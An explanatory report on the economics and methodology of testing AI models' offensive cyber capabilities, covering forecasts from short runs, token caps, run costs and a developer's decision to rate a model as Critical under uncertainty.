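Testers could avoid most of the cost of long runs if they could predict the results from short ones. AISI lists this as an open question and is developing methods for it. The methods described earlier for predicting pass@k estimate the effect of extra attempts, but not what a longer attempt would achieve.

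AISI's logarithmic rule gives a simple forecast. Suppose testers run the hypothetical model five times on each of 71 tasks with a cap of 4 million tokens. They measure a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens and 10.4% at 4 million, then extend the line to 50 million. If $y_2$ and $y_4$ are the two measured rates, the forecast is

$$y_4+3.64\,(y_4-y_2)\approx 30\%$$

The factor of 3.64, the number of doublings between 4 million and 50 million tokens, also multiplies any error in the measured gain. With 355 independent attempts, the forecast has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, giving a range of 19% to 41%. That range is too wide to settle a decision with a 20% threshold, even if the logarithmic rule holds exactly.

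The rule may not hold for longer runs. Forecasts from short runs on The Last Ones would have predicted no completions for Mythos Preview and too many steps for GLM-5.2. Short runs are more useful for deciding which models and tasks need long ones.

Task length is another guide, because longer tasks need more tokens. Testers could mark a failure as uninformative if the token cap was well below what a task of that length normally needs. Newer models may need fewer tokens, so an estimate based on length can't replace a real run.

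Testers can also raise the cap in stages, starting low and letting attempts that are still running continue to a higher cap. They can stop early if the model crosses the threshold.

### The cost of a larger budget

AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost

$$71\times 5\times \$10=\$3{,}550$$

per model. The average is low because many attempts succeed or stop early. On the hardest tasks, most attempts fail and run to the cap. At AISI's estimated price for Claude Opus 4.6, which works out at $0.85 per million tokens, a full 50-million-token run costs about $43. If all 355 attempts reached the cap, the total would be about $15,000.

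Ranges cost more because an attack has many linked steps and one attempt can use 100 million tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 1.6 times the price of Opus 4.6. If the mix of tokens were the same, a 100-million-token run with Mythos 5.2 would cost about $136, and ten attempts at each of three ranges would cost about $4,100. These figures exclude the cost of building the networks and the time people spend checking the results.

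A test that aims to rule out rare successes costs much more. At $10 per attempt, 1,000 attempts at each of the 71 tasks would cost $710,000. Testers could spend less by choosing a few tasks that represent the most serious threats. Making 1,000 attempts at each of ten such tasks would cost $100,000 at the same price, or about $430,000 if every attempt ran to the cap.

Falling prices also limit how long a decision stays valid. Mythos Preview's list price in April 2026 was about three times that of Mythos 5.2 in November. An attack that cost $1,000 in April would cost about $320 in November for the same number of tokens, even with no improvement in skill. A developer that relies on an attack being too expensive therefore has to allow for later prices.

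### The case for modest caps

Testers can run every model with a high budget cap and also report its score at a lower one. This makes models as easy to compare as a modest fixed cap would, unless the agents are told their budget and adjust their approach to it.

Modest caps also save money. Smaller institutes and university groups may not be able to afford hundreds of long runs, so a cheap test that they can repeat for every model is valuable. Saving a few thousand dollars is a weak reason for a large developer to stop testing early when it is about to release a model to millions of people. Cost is a better reason not to run tens of thousands of attempts, but a developer that limits its testing for this reason should publish what the smaller test couldn't rule out.

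Many attackers have few resources, so a score from a high-budget test may exaggerate the threat they pose. This is a good reason to use a low budget when a threshold concerns cheap attacks on large numbers of poorly protected targets. That reason does not apply to OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns well-protected systems whose likely attackers can afford long runs.

A very large budget can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because an attacker with the same money could hire an expert. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, an expert's 20 hours on The Last Ones would cost $2,000, while the earlier estimate for Mythos Preview was about $1,400 per completed attack. On cost alone, the model would offer only a modest advantage, but an attacker using it needs no skilled accomplice and can run many copies at once. A high-budget test should therefore include an estimate of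 what the same money would buy without the model.

Developers can also act before the tests are conclusive. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It tightened its internal controls and rated the model as Critical in the system card it published on 3 September. Acting on doubt requires fewer attempts than proving that a model is below a threshold. Legitimate users bear some of the burden, since OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol can also get in the way of harmless work.
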